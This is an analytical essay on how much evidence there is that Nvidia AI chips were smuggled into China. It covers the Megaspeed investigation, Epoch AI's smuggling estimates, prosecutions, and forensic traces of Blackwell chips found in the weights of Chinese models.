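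Nvidia's disclosures to the US government left out about 50,000 chips that Megaspeed had bought, worth billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg reporting that Freedom Bunker relays. The gap may be innocent, because Nvidia sells mostly to server makers and may have had to reconstruct some sales from other firms' records. But if the report is accurate, Nvidia either didn't know how many of its chips Megaspeed had bought or didn't tell the government. A count based on the same figures would have missed those chips.

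Huang also told the House committees that he didn't know or couldn't recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to Business Today. The answer was surprising, since Nvidia claimed to have counted Megaspeed's chips and the hearing was held largely to discuss Megaspeed, though a chief executive can reasonably leave such figures to his staff.

A count also shows only what was there on the day it was made. In her opening statement, Elizabeth Warren, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, attributed the counting claim to Huang and said it was inconsistent with reports of Megaspeed's chips in Shanghai data centres (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If those reports are right, the chips could have left after the count, or the count could have missed them. Warren called the claim a lie, but the reports alone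 don't show what Huang knew when he made it.

Nvidia could make the claim much easier to check by giving an independent auditor the serial numbers of every chip that went into Megaspeed's servers, including those sold through server makers. The auditor could then compare them with the machines in the racks. Confidentiality would be a weak objection, because the auditor wouldn't have to publish the list.

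### What the decision to stop selling shows

Nvidia's decision in June 2025 to stop supplying Megaspeed is more informative than its denials. Sellers deny diversion whether or not it happened, but they don't routinely turn away a customer that buys billions of dollars' worth of equipment. At the very least, somebody with authority at Nvidia thought continuing the sales was riskier than stopping them.

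Nvidia's decision to stop selling is weaker evidence about Megaspeed if Nvidia had other reasons to stop. Investigators had asked for its sales records the month before. A cautious lawyer might have advised stopping then, since an exporter that keeps selling after a warning sign may later struggle to argue that it didn't know about any diversion.

Suppose Nvidia would stop selling after such a request in 80% of cases where the customer had diverted chips and 40% of cases where it hadn't. Its decision to stop would then raise the probability of diversion from 50% to 67%. If Nvidia were cautious enough to stop in 70% of innocent cases, the probability would rise to only 53%. If it had cut off Megaspeed before any government inquiry, the decision would have been much stronger evidence, because fear of investigators couldn't explain it.

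The cost of the decision is also easy to overstate. Nvidia's chips were in short supply, so the company could probably have sold Megaspeed's share to someone else. It may have given up little more than a good relationship with a fast-growing customer.

It's also unclear whether the sales stopped completely. Nvidia says it cut off all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Yet Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors that November, worth about $787 million, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker.

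Chris McGuire, a China technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether the no-sell list had covered Speedmatrix and another subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). If it hadn't, Nvidia could have followed the list while its chips still reached the same group of companies. A server maker or distributor might also have delivered chips it bought before the cut-off. The import records don't show who sold the chips or when, and a delivery to Malaysia doesn't prove that the chips reached China. But the records do show that Megaspeed received Nvidia's newest chips despite being on the no-sell list.

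The imports arrived in the same month that Huang told Bloomberg there was no diversion. He told the Senate that he had learned of the no-sell decision some time after Teter made it and couldn't recall when. If he knew about it in November 2025, he left out the fact most likely to make his audience doubt him. If he didn't know, he was speaking about diversion unaware that his own company had cut off a customer he knew was under investigation. In either case, his statement deserves little weight, even if he wasn't being dishonest.

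Nvidia's dealings with the investigators are harder to interpret. In August 2025 Teter contacted the Commerce agents working on the case after they declined a meeting. According to RedState, he told them that their superior, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, had led him to believe Nvidia could speak to them. Some Justice Department officials worried that Kessler's contact with Nvidia had "tainted the investigation", according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by Freedom Bunker. Nvidia says it was trying to provide information and help stop illegal shipments. Commerce says Kessler never ordered anyone to share information with Nvidia.

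Nvidia might have sent that email to help, or to find out what investigators knew. The sales figures it provided afterwards are better evidence of its motive. A company trying to help would have wanted those figures to be complete, so the reported 50,000-chip gap counts somewhat against Nvidia's explanation, unless Nvidia couldn't see the missing sales.

### The trade listing and what remains unproved

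On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Speedmatrix and Apex, to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export controls, and officials will start from a "presumption of denial", according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

Commerce justified the listing by the risk that advanced chips would reach unauthorised users. This standard is much lower than a criminal court's, and the listing doesn't in itself prove a crime, as Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* points out.

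The timing makes the listing even weaker evidence. Commerce had been investigating for about two years and had added nobody to the list since October 2025. It listed Megaspeed ten days after the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained on television that the company wasn't on the list. By then Commerce had a strong political reason to act, whether or not its agents had found anything new. Bessent's claim that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months is more interesting, because it suggests that officials were worried before the scandal broke. But he was blaming another department, and he didn't give the agencies' evidence.

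HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports that McGuire argued the listing would have no effect, because Commerce had left out a provision that extends American rules to chips made abroad. It also notes that other American rules might still cover those chips. The licence requirement that took effect four days earlier for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand may close much of the gap.

Megaspeed said in mid-November that its business was legitimate and lawful and that it complied with US export controls. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted advanced chips subject to American restrictions. These denials are weak evidence, as any accused firm's are. Alibaba's is also narrow, since it doesn't address what Megaspeed did or who used Megaspeed's servers.

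That omission matters because the allegations go beyond smuggled hardware. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. If Megaspeed rented servers in Malaysia to Chinese companies, Huang could be right that it "did not divert chips to China" even though those companies used the chips. Lawyers dispute whether that would have broken the rules in force at the time.

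By early December 2026 prosecutors hadn't publicly charged Megaspeed, and nobody had proved in court that any chip it bought had reached China. The reports of its chips in Shanghai, if accurate, would establish that some had, but not who sent them or whether Megaspeed's managers knew. Nobody had proved that Nvidia knew of diversion and sold anyway. The lack of charges is only slight evidence in Megaspeed's favour, because the alleged trade crossed several countries that have cooperated poorly with each other. RedState reports that Singapore held the former chief executive's passport for eight months while it sought American help tracing server shipments, and that two people familiar with the case described Washington's cooperation as limited.

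Huang has 30 days from the hearing to answer senators' follow-up questions in writing, and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records. Huang couldn't say at the hearing when Nvidia had told Commerce that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed. The company's emails should show the date and whether Nvidia mentioned the boxes. Nvidia's claim that it was trying to help would look much stronger if it reported the boxes to investigators in June 2025, but its public denials would look considerably worse if it kept quiet about them until Huang's testimony.

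## Evidence from outside the interested firms

Prosecutors, reporters and independent researchers have tried to find out how many chips reach China and who uses them. Their findings can corroborate a company's claim only if they come from a different source than the claim, and multiple articles about the same leak add no evidence beyond the leak itself.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a Chinese developer used smuggled chips. Three newspapers then report that it did, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. If each paper found its own evidence, the odds become 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, and the probability rises to about 94%. If all three are repeating one leak, the ratio of 4 counts only once, and the probability rises to 50%.

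Readers often can't tell which of these has happened, and even a small chance of a shared source matters. Suppose a source would report a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, which gives the ratio of 4. If the claim is false, three separate sources would all report it only 0.8% of the time, but a single shared source would report it 20% of the time. A 10% chance that the papers share a source therefore lowers the probability that the claim is true from 94% to 83%, and a 50% chance lowers it to 61%.

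The story about dismantled data centres, which Nvidia called far-fetched, came from one report. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (December 2025) said that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) and Tom's Hardware repeated this and credited The Information, so they are not independent evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, the report relied on six unnamed sources. They could each have known about the chips independently, or they could all have heard about the same shipment from one manager. The number of chips also changed as the story was repeated. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives the figure in The Information's report as about 2,000.

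### How Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China. It estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of all the AI computing power in the country. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. Newer chips count for more than one, and the figures in Epoch AI's list of cases imply that a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, counts for about 2.5.

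Epoch AI's central estimate is 466,000 physical chips, with a range of 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Fernholz writes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Epoch AI estimated about two million smuggled chips, which is above the top of Epoch AI's published range in either unit.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from how chips leave legitimate supply chains and from how they sell in China.

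The first method starts with alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have arrived, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. The result depends most on the assumed detection rate. If 100,000 H100-equivalents were detected, the total would be 1 million at a detection rate of 10%, but 125,000 at 80%. Epoch AI uses a central rate of about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note.

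Nobody has measured how much chip smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI based its estimate partly on research into the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling should be detected more often than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. This is a reasonable argument for preferring 25% to 1%, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 15% from 50%.

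The list also depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which make up almost nine tenths of its computing power. The Megaspeed entry is the gap between import records and a count by Nvidia's own staff, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. The first method produces a central estimate of 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

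In its second method, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each, or 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total to about 144,000. The actual model lets sellers differ in size, so a few very large ones can push the total higher. For April to July 2025, Epoch AI raises the ceiling because the Financial Times reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, moved almost $400 million of chips in that period. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

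The counts of sellers come from reporters. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. These sellers are interested sources too, since a dealer looking for customers has good reason to overstate his stock.

Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two methods, giving more weight to the first. Averaging makes the final range narrower than either original range, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. The errors partly overlap. Five small cases appear in both lists, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 were also in the Super Micro case. Still, a mistake about detection rates wouldn't cause a mistake about the number of sellers, so the rough agreement between the two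 methods is some evidence that neither is wildly wrong.

### Other estimates and other records

Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's estimate for the number of chips smuggled that year is 169,000, well inside the CNAS range. The CNAS figure is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 660,000 because it covers only one year and counts individual chips.

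The agreement is weaker corroboration than it looks because the estimates share inputs. Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and how much each typically sells. The newsletter ChinaTalk started its 2025 projection from the CNAS figure for 2024. If reporters in 2024 misjudged the size of the market, all three estimates probably contain the same mistake.

Trade statistics are another source of evidence. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports a September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, which found trade figures consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of advanced chips through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. At about $31,000 a chip, the average price in the Super Micro case, that is about 96,000 chips. The figures do not prove smuggling, and customs data can be wrong when importers describe their goods inaccurately.

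Chinese purchasing records are even more independent of the American companies. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 procurement records from the Chinese military and government for the data company WireScreen. He traced a network of 374 companies and organisations, including army units, defence universities, state-owned firms and shell companies, and found that many notices named Nvidia products. An army office publishing a tender has no obvious reason to mislead Washington about smuggling, and admitting that it wants American chips is mildly embarrassing.

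A tender shows that a buyer wanted an Nvidia chip, but the chip may never have arrived. The models Costello names include the A800 and H800, which Nvidia could sell to ordinary Chinese buyers until the rules changed in October 2023. The records are good evidence of continuing demand from military buyers, but weaker evidence of how many chips those buyers received.

### What prosecutors have charged

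American prosecutions provide firmer evidence about much smaller quantities. The largest case, the Super Micro indictment, involves an alleged $2.5 billion, and Epoch AI lists about 80,000 chips for it. Epoch lists 1,776 chips for Hao Global, about 1,600 for ALX Solutions and 400 older A100s for Janford Realtor, which together come to less than 5% of the Super Micro figure.

Epoch AI cites a plea deal as its reason to believe that Hao Global's chips reached China. A plea is better evidence than an untested charge, even though it may bring a lighter sentence. But the case involved only 1,776 chips, which make up less than 1% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list. Even in the Super Micro case, the $510 million of servers that prosecutors explicitly say arrived in China would hold only about 16,000 chips at the case's average price, or roughly 4% of Epoch AI's central estimate in H100-equivalents.

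The gap between the charges and the estimate doesn't show that the estimate is too high. Cases cover only the smuggling that investigators caught and thought they could prove, and they become public late. Prosecutors also have little reach inside China, where selling the chips is legal. A rise in the sums charged could reflect more smuggling or just more agents investigating it.

Adding every sum together would also be a mistake, because some may cover the same machines. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025, while prosecutors date the $510 million of Super Micro servers to April and May. If these overlap, a reporter in the Chinese market and an investigator on the export side have corroborated each other about the shared machines, but a total that includes both sums counts those machines twice.

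Prosecutors are more useful for showing how smuggling works, because they can obtain private messages. Fortune (2026) describes court records from a case against three defendants, including men named Zheng and Kelly. Kelly allegedly wrote that the business was "lucrative" and made millions in profit on each order, and that he wanted people who could find buyers or customers in China willing to act as a front company. Zheng allegedly replied 28 minutes later, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." He wanted the lines deleted and assured Kelly that nobody could use mere talk as evidence against them.

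If the messages are genuine, they are good evidence of an intention to conceal, because neither man was writing for an official or an investor. They are weaker evidence of how much money was involved, because Kelly was looking for partners, and people doing that tend to exaggerate the profits.

In the Janford case, authorities said that a company called a realtor had never taken part in a property transaction (Fortune, 2025). The indictment alleges that one of the four defendants supplied GPUs through his electronics company in Alabama. The case concerned 400 chips of a type that Nvidia had since replaced twice. Each defendant faced up to 20 years in prison for evading export controls, 10 for smuggling and 20 for each count of money laundering. Such penalties give people in the trade a strong reason to keep quiet.

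### Traces of Blackwell chips in published models

In November 2026, evidence came from files that the Chinese developers had published themselves. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, examines the weights of open models. Weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine a model's answers.

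The method relies on the way software chooses the numbers a model starts with.

1. Before training begins, software fills the weights with random-looking numbers. A generator called Philox produces them from a starting number, or seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequences.
2. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, divides this job among parallel workers on the GPU. How many workers it uses depends on the chip's processing units. Hopper chips such as the H100 have 132 of these, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.
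3. The number of workers determines where each random number ends up. In a simplified example that Kasanmascheff repeats, one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same numbers would go to positions 1, 41 and 81.
4. Training changes most of the starting values, but some survive, for instance those reserved for symbols that never appeared in the training data.
5. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values. He then tested each match on weights that he had kept out of the search.

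The last step matters because a few of the six trillion combinations should fit by luck. In DePue's statistical model, the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The best matches for the six Chinese models he links to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations, so luck does not plausibly explain them.

| Developer | Model | Matching Nvidia chips | Test on a physical Blackwell chip |
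| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | B200 or B300 | A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 rows exactly |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | No |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 | A GB200 reproduced all 13 rows tested |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | No |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | B200 or B300 | No |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | GB200 or GB300 | No |

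The physical test on DeepSeek's models is the most convincing part of this evidence. DePue found that DeepSeek had used the same seed for V4-Flash and its older V3 model, so he could compare the chips with the seed held constant. The Russian technology site iXBT's *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that an H100 reproduced all 57,344 of V3's surviving values and a B300 could not. For V4-Flash, the B300 matched 445 rows of weights bit for bit and 16 more very closely, while training had partly altered the other 8. The H100 matched none of these rows.

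DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it matched the disclosure every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. With only 24 models, the error rate could still be as high as about 12%, at the 95% confidence level. The test also leaves out developers who keep their hardware secret. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, found that disclosure was sparse among its 4,000 most downloaded models.

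The method doesn't find Blackwell in every model, which counts in its favour. The newest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched Hopper chips, according to Soha's Vietnamese report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. DePue recovered no trace from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The one alternative DePue identified is the MI300X, a chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD. It has 304 processing units and reproduces the Blackwell layouts when all but 148 or 152 of them are switched off. He excluded it for V4-Flash through a small difference in how the two companies' chips do arithmetic. Of 377 surviving values where their results would differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He hasn't excluded AMD for the other five models, but a developer would have needed an unusual reason to disable half of every chip. The AMD explanation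 wouldn't help the developers much anyway, because the US also restricts exports of that hardware to China, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

### What the weights leave open

The trace identifies the chip that created the model's starting values, but a developer could create them on one machine and train the model on another. Hugging Face notes that DeepSeek is widely reported to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, though DeepSeek hasn't disclosed this in its technical papers. Training a model on the hardware that set it up is simpler, so DeepSeek probably did at least some of the training on Blackwell chips, but DePue's evidence for this is indirect.

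The six models also did not come from six separate training runs. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1-Pro by training K3 further, so the newer model would have inherited the trace even if Moonshot had used different chips by then.

DePue's estimates of how many chips the developers used are much less reliable than his identification of the chip type. He works backwards from a model's size and its amount of training data, and assumes that Blackwell chips did all the training at 35% of their rated speed. This gives 1,000 to 1,500 chips for V4-Flash, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500, and about 12,000 for the five largest runs. The Vanguard reports that the authors say they aren't confident in these figures.

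Even if all 12,000 were smuggled, they would come to about 30,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of Epoch AI's central estimate. The analysis therefore doesn't show whether that estimate is too high or too low.

It also can't show where the chips were. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to 32 racks of GB200 chips in Jakarta, apparently lawfully. A model INF Tech created there would carry the same trace as one created on a smuggled server in China.

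Suppose a reader initially gave a 40% chance that a developer had used no Blackwell chips, a 40% chance that it had rented them abroad and a 20% chance that it had used smuggled ones. If the model's weights rule out the first possibility, the chance of renting rises to 67% and the chance of smuggling to 33%. Renting is still twice as likely as smuggling because the weights would look the same either way. The weights also can't settle the dispute over whether such renting was lawful.

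Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* calls the method clever and simple. The method has an unusual advantage over almost all other evidence in this field because DeepSeek, which had a commercial stake in what people believed about its chips, presumably didn't know that a few unused rows in a public file would reveal them. Developers who now know this could create the starting values on another chip or overwrite the unused rows, so the absence of a trace in future models will be weaker evidence than it was in 2026.

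### Who checked the analysis

DePue is not a disinterested outsider, because he used to work at OpenAI, which competes with all four developers. Claburn reports in *Chinese AI labs are training models on Nvidia's Blackwell despite export controls* that DePue left OpenAI in 2026 to start Unemployment Labs. Claburn describes it as a research consultancy, while Fernholz calls it a nonprofit research group. A consultancy has clients and a nonprofit usually has donors, so these descriptions leave it unclear who pays for the work.

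DePue's background matters less than it would if the claim depended on his word, because anyone can download the weights and rent a B300, so a false result would be embarrassing and easy to expose. He also published caveats that an advocate might have left out, including that his findings don't show that anybody broke export controls.

According to Soha, DePue says that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked the results. They are well qualified to spot a mistake in the code. But their employers gain if governments believe that Chinese models depend on American chips, and anonymity protects the researchers' reputations if they are wrong. The public also has only DePue's word that they approved the results. Their reported approval should reassure readers a little about the method, but it isn't a second source.

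A full outside replication would be much better evidence. Soha cites a 14 November analysis by New Runtime, which found that the public code repository held data from five sets of weights, but none from DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. It also found that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Accounts of the materials differ, and Kasanmascheff reports that DePue offers the scripts and test outputs to reviewers on request. A repeat by a university or one of the Chinese developers would be more convincing than another check by an American laboratory.

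### Officials who cite intelligence

Months before DePue published, US officials had accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using Blackwell chips. The officials gave no technical evidence, so outsiders have to judge the claims partly by when the officials made them and what they could have known.

In early 2026 an unnamed senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, believed to be in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. The official wouldn't say how DeepSeek had got the chips, and expected it to remove technical signs of American chips before the release. If that model was V4, DeepSeek didn't remove them all, because DePue found traces in both versions.

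The weights now support the official's claim about the type of chip, but not the claim about Inner Mongolia. The only sources for a location in China are the official and The Information's six informants, and the official spoke after their story had appeared. A reader who starts at a 20% probability that the chips were in China, and gives the official's statement and the story a likelihood ratio of 4 each, would reach 80% if the official had separate intelligence. The reader would reach only 50% if the official's agency had relied on the same informants or on the article. Nobody outside the government can tell which applies.

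The timing is more informative in Moonshot's case. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, claimed that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had also used GB300s in Thailand. Tom's Hardware reported that Moonshot released K3's weights the following week, so Kratsios can't have got his claim from the public files. DePue's match to the GB200 or GB300 is therefore good corroboration that Moonshot used that class of chip.

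It doesn't corroborate the word "acquired". The word matters legally because Moonshot might have been allowed to rent the Thai chips but could hardly have acquired the servers without somebody breaking American rules. Fernholz reports that Kratsios cited intelligence sources. Their information might have come from intercepted messages, but it might equally have come from an American cloud provider or laboratory with a stake in the answer. In that case, the public would be hearing a company's claim on the government's authority.

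Officials also have mixed incentives. Accusing Moonshot helps an administration that wants tighter rules on renting chips, but it also means admitting that the existing controls didn't work. That makes it somewhat less likely that officials invented the accusation, though a government can blame a foreign company for evasion without looking very foolish.

### A short seller's evidence

Culper Research is a short seller, and its financial interest is the opposite of Nvidia's. It borrows shares and sells them, hoping to profit by buying them back at a lower price.

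According to Fernholz, the short seller Culper published a report in May 2026 arguing that Nvidia had a "China problem" because Chinese demand, through remote data centres or smuggling, drove a significant share of its revenue. A short seller can profit from such a report even if it is wrong, as long as enough investors believe it for a few days. Opposed advocates are still useful, because a short seller also has good reason to spend money searching company records that Nvidia would prefer nobody read.

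Culper had a strong reason to exaggerate how much Nvidia depended on China, but a weaker one to exaggerate how much of the trade was illegal. According to Fernholz, Culper was betting on Beijing favouring China's own chip industry, not on an American crackdown. It expected Beijing's policy to cost Nvidia billions of dollars in Chinese demand. That bet would pay off just as well if every Chinese customer were renting chips lawfully.

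Part of Culper's report alleged that Megaspeed had backing from Chinese firms that couldn't legally buy American chips. The Commerce Department had opened its own investigation in 2024, so its suspicions can't have started with the report. But Culper could have drawn on press coverage of that investigation, and any allegation it took from there would add no evidence. Bank records, company filings or photographs that Culper found itself would count as separate evidence, however much it earned from publishing them.

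## Company claims about how capable China's AI and chips are

On 30 April 2025 Anthropic and Nvidia both said that Chinese AI was advancing quickly, but they asked the US government for opposite policies. Anthropic defended the Diffusion Rule in a blog post, under the heading "DeepSeek Shows Controls Work". According to Fortune, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a conference in Washington that "China is right behind us" and that any new version of the rule had to recognise how much the world had changed.

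Both firms gain if officials believe that China is close behind in AI, so their agreement on this point is weak evidence that it is true. Anthropic can ask for tighter controls to protect a narrow lead, and Nvidia can say that the existing controls have failed. They disagree about why China has advanced and how a chip ban affects its progress.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

Nvidia's argument, pieced together from its statements in 2025 and 2026, runs as follows:

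1. China is close behind the United States in AI. Nvidia said in May 2025 that China had "highly capable AI experts at every layer of the AI stack", according to McKay's *NVIDIA and Anthropic Clash Over AI Chip Export Controls*. This is measurable once somebody decides whether to compare models, chips or researchers.
2. Export controls cost Nvidia its Chinese customers. Huang said that month that its share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years, according to Vaid's *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'* (2025). This is measurable.
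3. The loss of Nvidia's chips made Chinese designers improve faster. Huang said that the controls gave them "the spirit, the energy and the government support". This is a claim about cause, and it depends on how fast they would have improved anyway.
4. Huawei will compete with American firms worldwide. This is mostly a forecast, although Huang said in 2026 that Huawei was already exporting its technology, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.
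5. The United States should therefore sell chips to China. This is a policy judgement.

Anthropic's argument has one more step:

1. Better AI needs more computing power. Anthropic cites scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing power. Researchers have measured this for past models.
2. Chinese developers are short of computing power. This is measurable in principle, but Anthropic relies largely on remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.
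3. Export controls are the reason. This is a claim about cause.
4. Chinese chips are weaker and scarcer than American ones. This is measurable. Anthropic calculated that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200.
5. The gap will widen, and by 2027 training on older chips could cost ten times as much. This is a forecast.
6. The United States should therefore keep the controls and tighten them. This is a policy judgement, and Anthropic drew on scaling laws again later in 2025 when it objected to the renewed H20 sales.

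Some of Huang's statements are too vague to test. Combs's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington* (2025) reports that in November 2025 he said China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI", after failing to persuade the administration to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips there. Observer credits Huang's lobbying with helping Nvidia regain access to the Chinese market by that December, but that success does not show that his claims were correct.

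### DeepSeek's chips

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, an American firm that supplies training data to AI developers, made a more specific claim in January 2025. McKenna's *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (2025) reports that he told CNBC his understanding was that DeepSeek had "about 50,000 H100s", which it couldn't discuss because of the export controls. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously", and neither man offered any evidence.

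Wang had a stake in the claim. That same week he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that "America must win the AI war", according to Semafor's *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (2025). The advertisement pointed readers to a plan for more federal investment in AI, some of which might well have gone to companies like his.

A month earlier, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had stated that the company trained V3, the model underlying R1, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The report gives a total of 2.788 million GPU hours, or about 57 days with every chip running, and a cost of $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. It says this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but much of the excited commentary about a "$6 million model" omitted that qualification.

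A company with 50,000 chips can train one model on 2,048 of them, so the paper doesn't contradict Wang. However, McKenna reports that DeepSeek also claimed it had access only to H800s and older A100s, which would be false if Wang was right. DeepSeek repeated the 2,048 figure in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), but that isn't independent confirmation.

The published design of V3 is a better check. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Llama took 30.84 million hours to train on the more powerful H100, about eleven times V3's figure. But V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of one), while Llama uses all 405 billion, also about eleven times as many. If the developers trained both models on similar amounts of text, this difference can explain V3's low figure without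 hidden chips.

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took DeepSeek's cost figure at face value. He noted that outsiders could verify V3's size but not the amount of text used to train it. The low figure also supported his argument that V3 was roughly what people should have expected given the industry's falling costs.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, which it said was "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". The Hopper generation also includes the H800 and H20. TechSpot gives the firm's breakdown as 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with orders for many more H20s, and notes that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it.

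If SemiAnalysis is right, Wang had the total about right but overstated the number of H100s by a factor of five. The difference matters because Nvidia could sell H800s to China until October 2023 and was still selling H20s there in January 2025, whereas Amodei reasoned that any H100s must have been smuggled. By that reasoning, Wang's figure implies 50,000 smuggled chips and SemiAnalysis's about 10,000. Nvidia had said that DeepSeek's work was "fully export control compliant", which would be hard to reconcile with either number.

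The matching totals of 50,000 don't count as two sources, since Wang may have been repeating a garbled version of the same reporting. Amodei had done the same when he said "50,000 H100's" in interviews. To his credit, he corrected himself in a footnote to the essay. He added that the correction didn't change the situation much, but it matters a great deal to an argument about smuggling.

### How many chips Huawei makes

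Huang called Huawei "one of the most formidable technology companies in the world" in April 2025, according to Cove's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI*. Six weeks later, Commerce Department under secretary Jeffrey Kessler gave Congress a much less alarming assessment, putting Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips in 2025 "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*.

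Nvidia had shipped about a million H20 chips to China the year before. Based on the performance figures in Anthropic's submission, 200,000 Huawei 910Cs would have had about as much computing power as 62,000 Nvidia GB200s.

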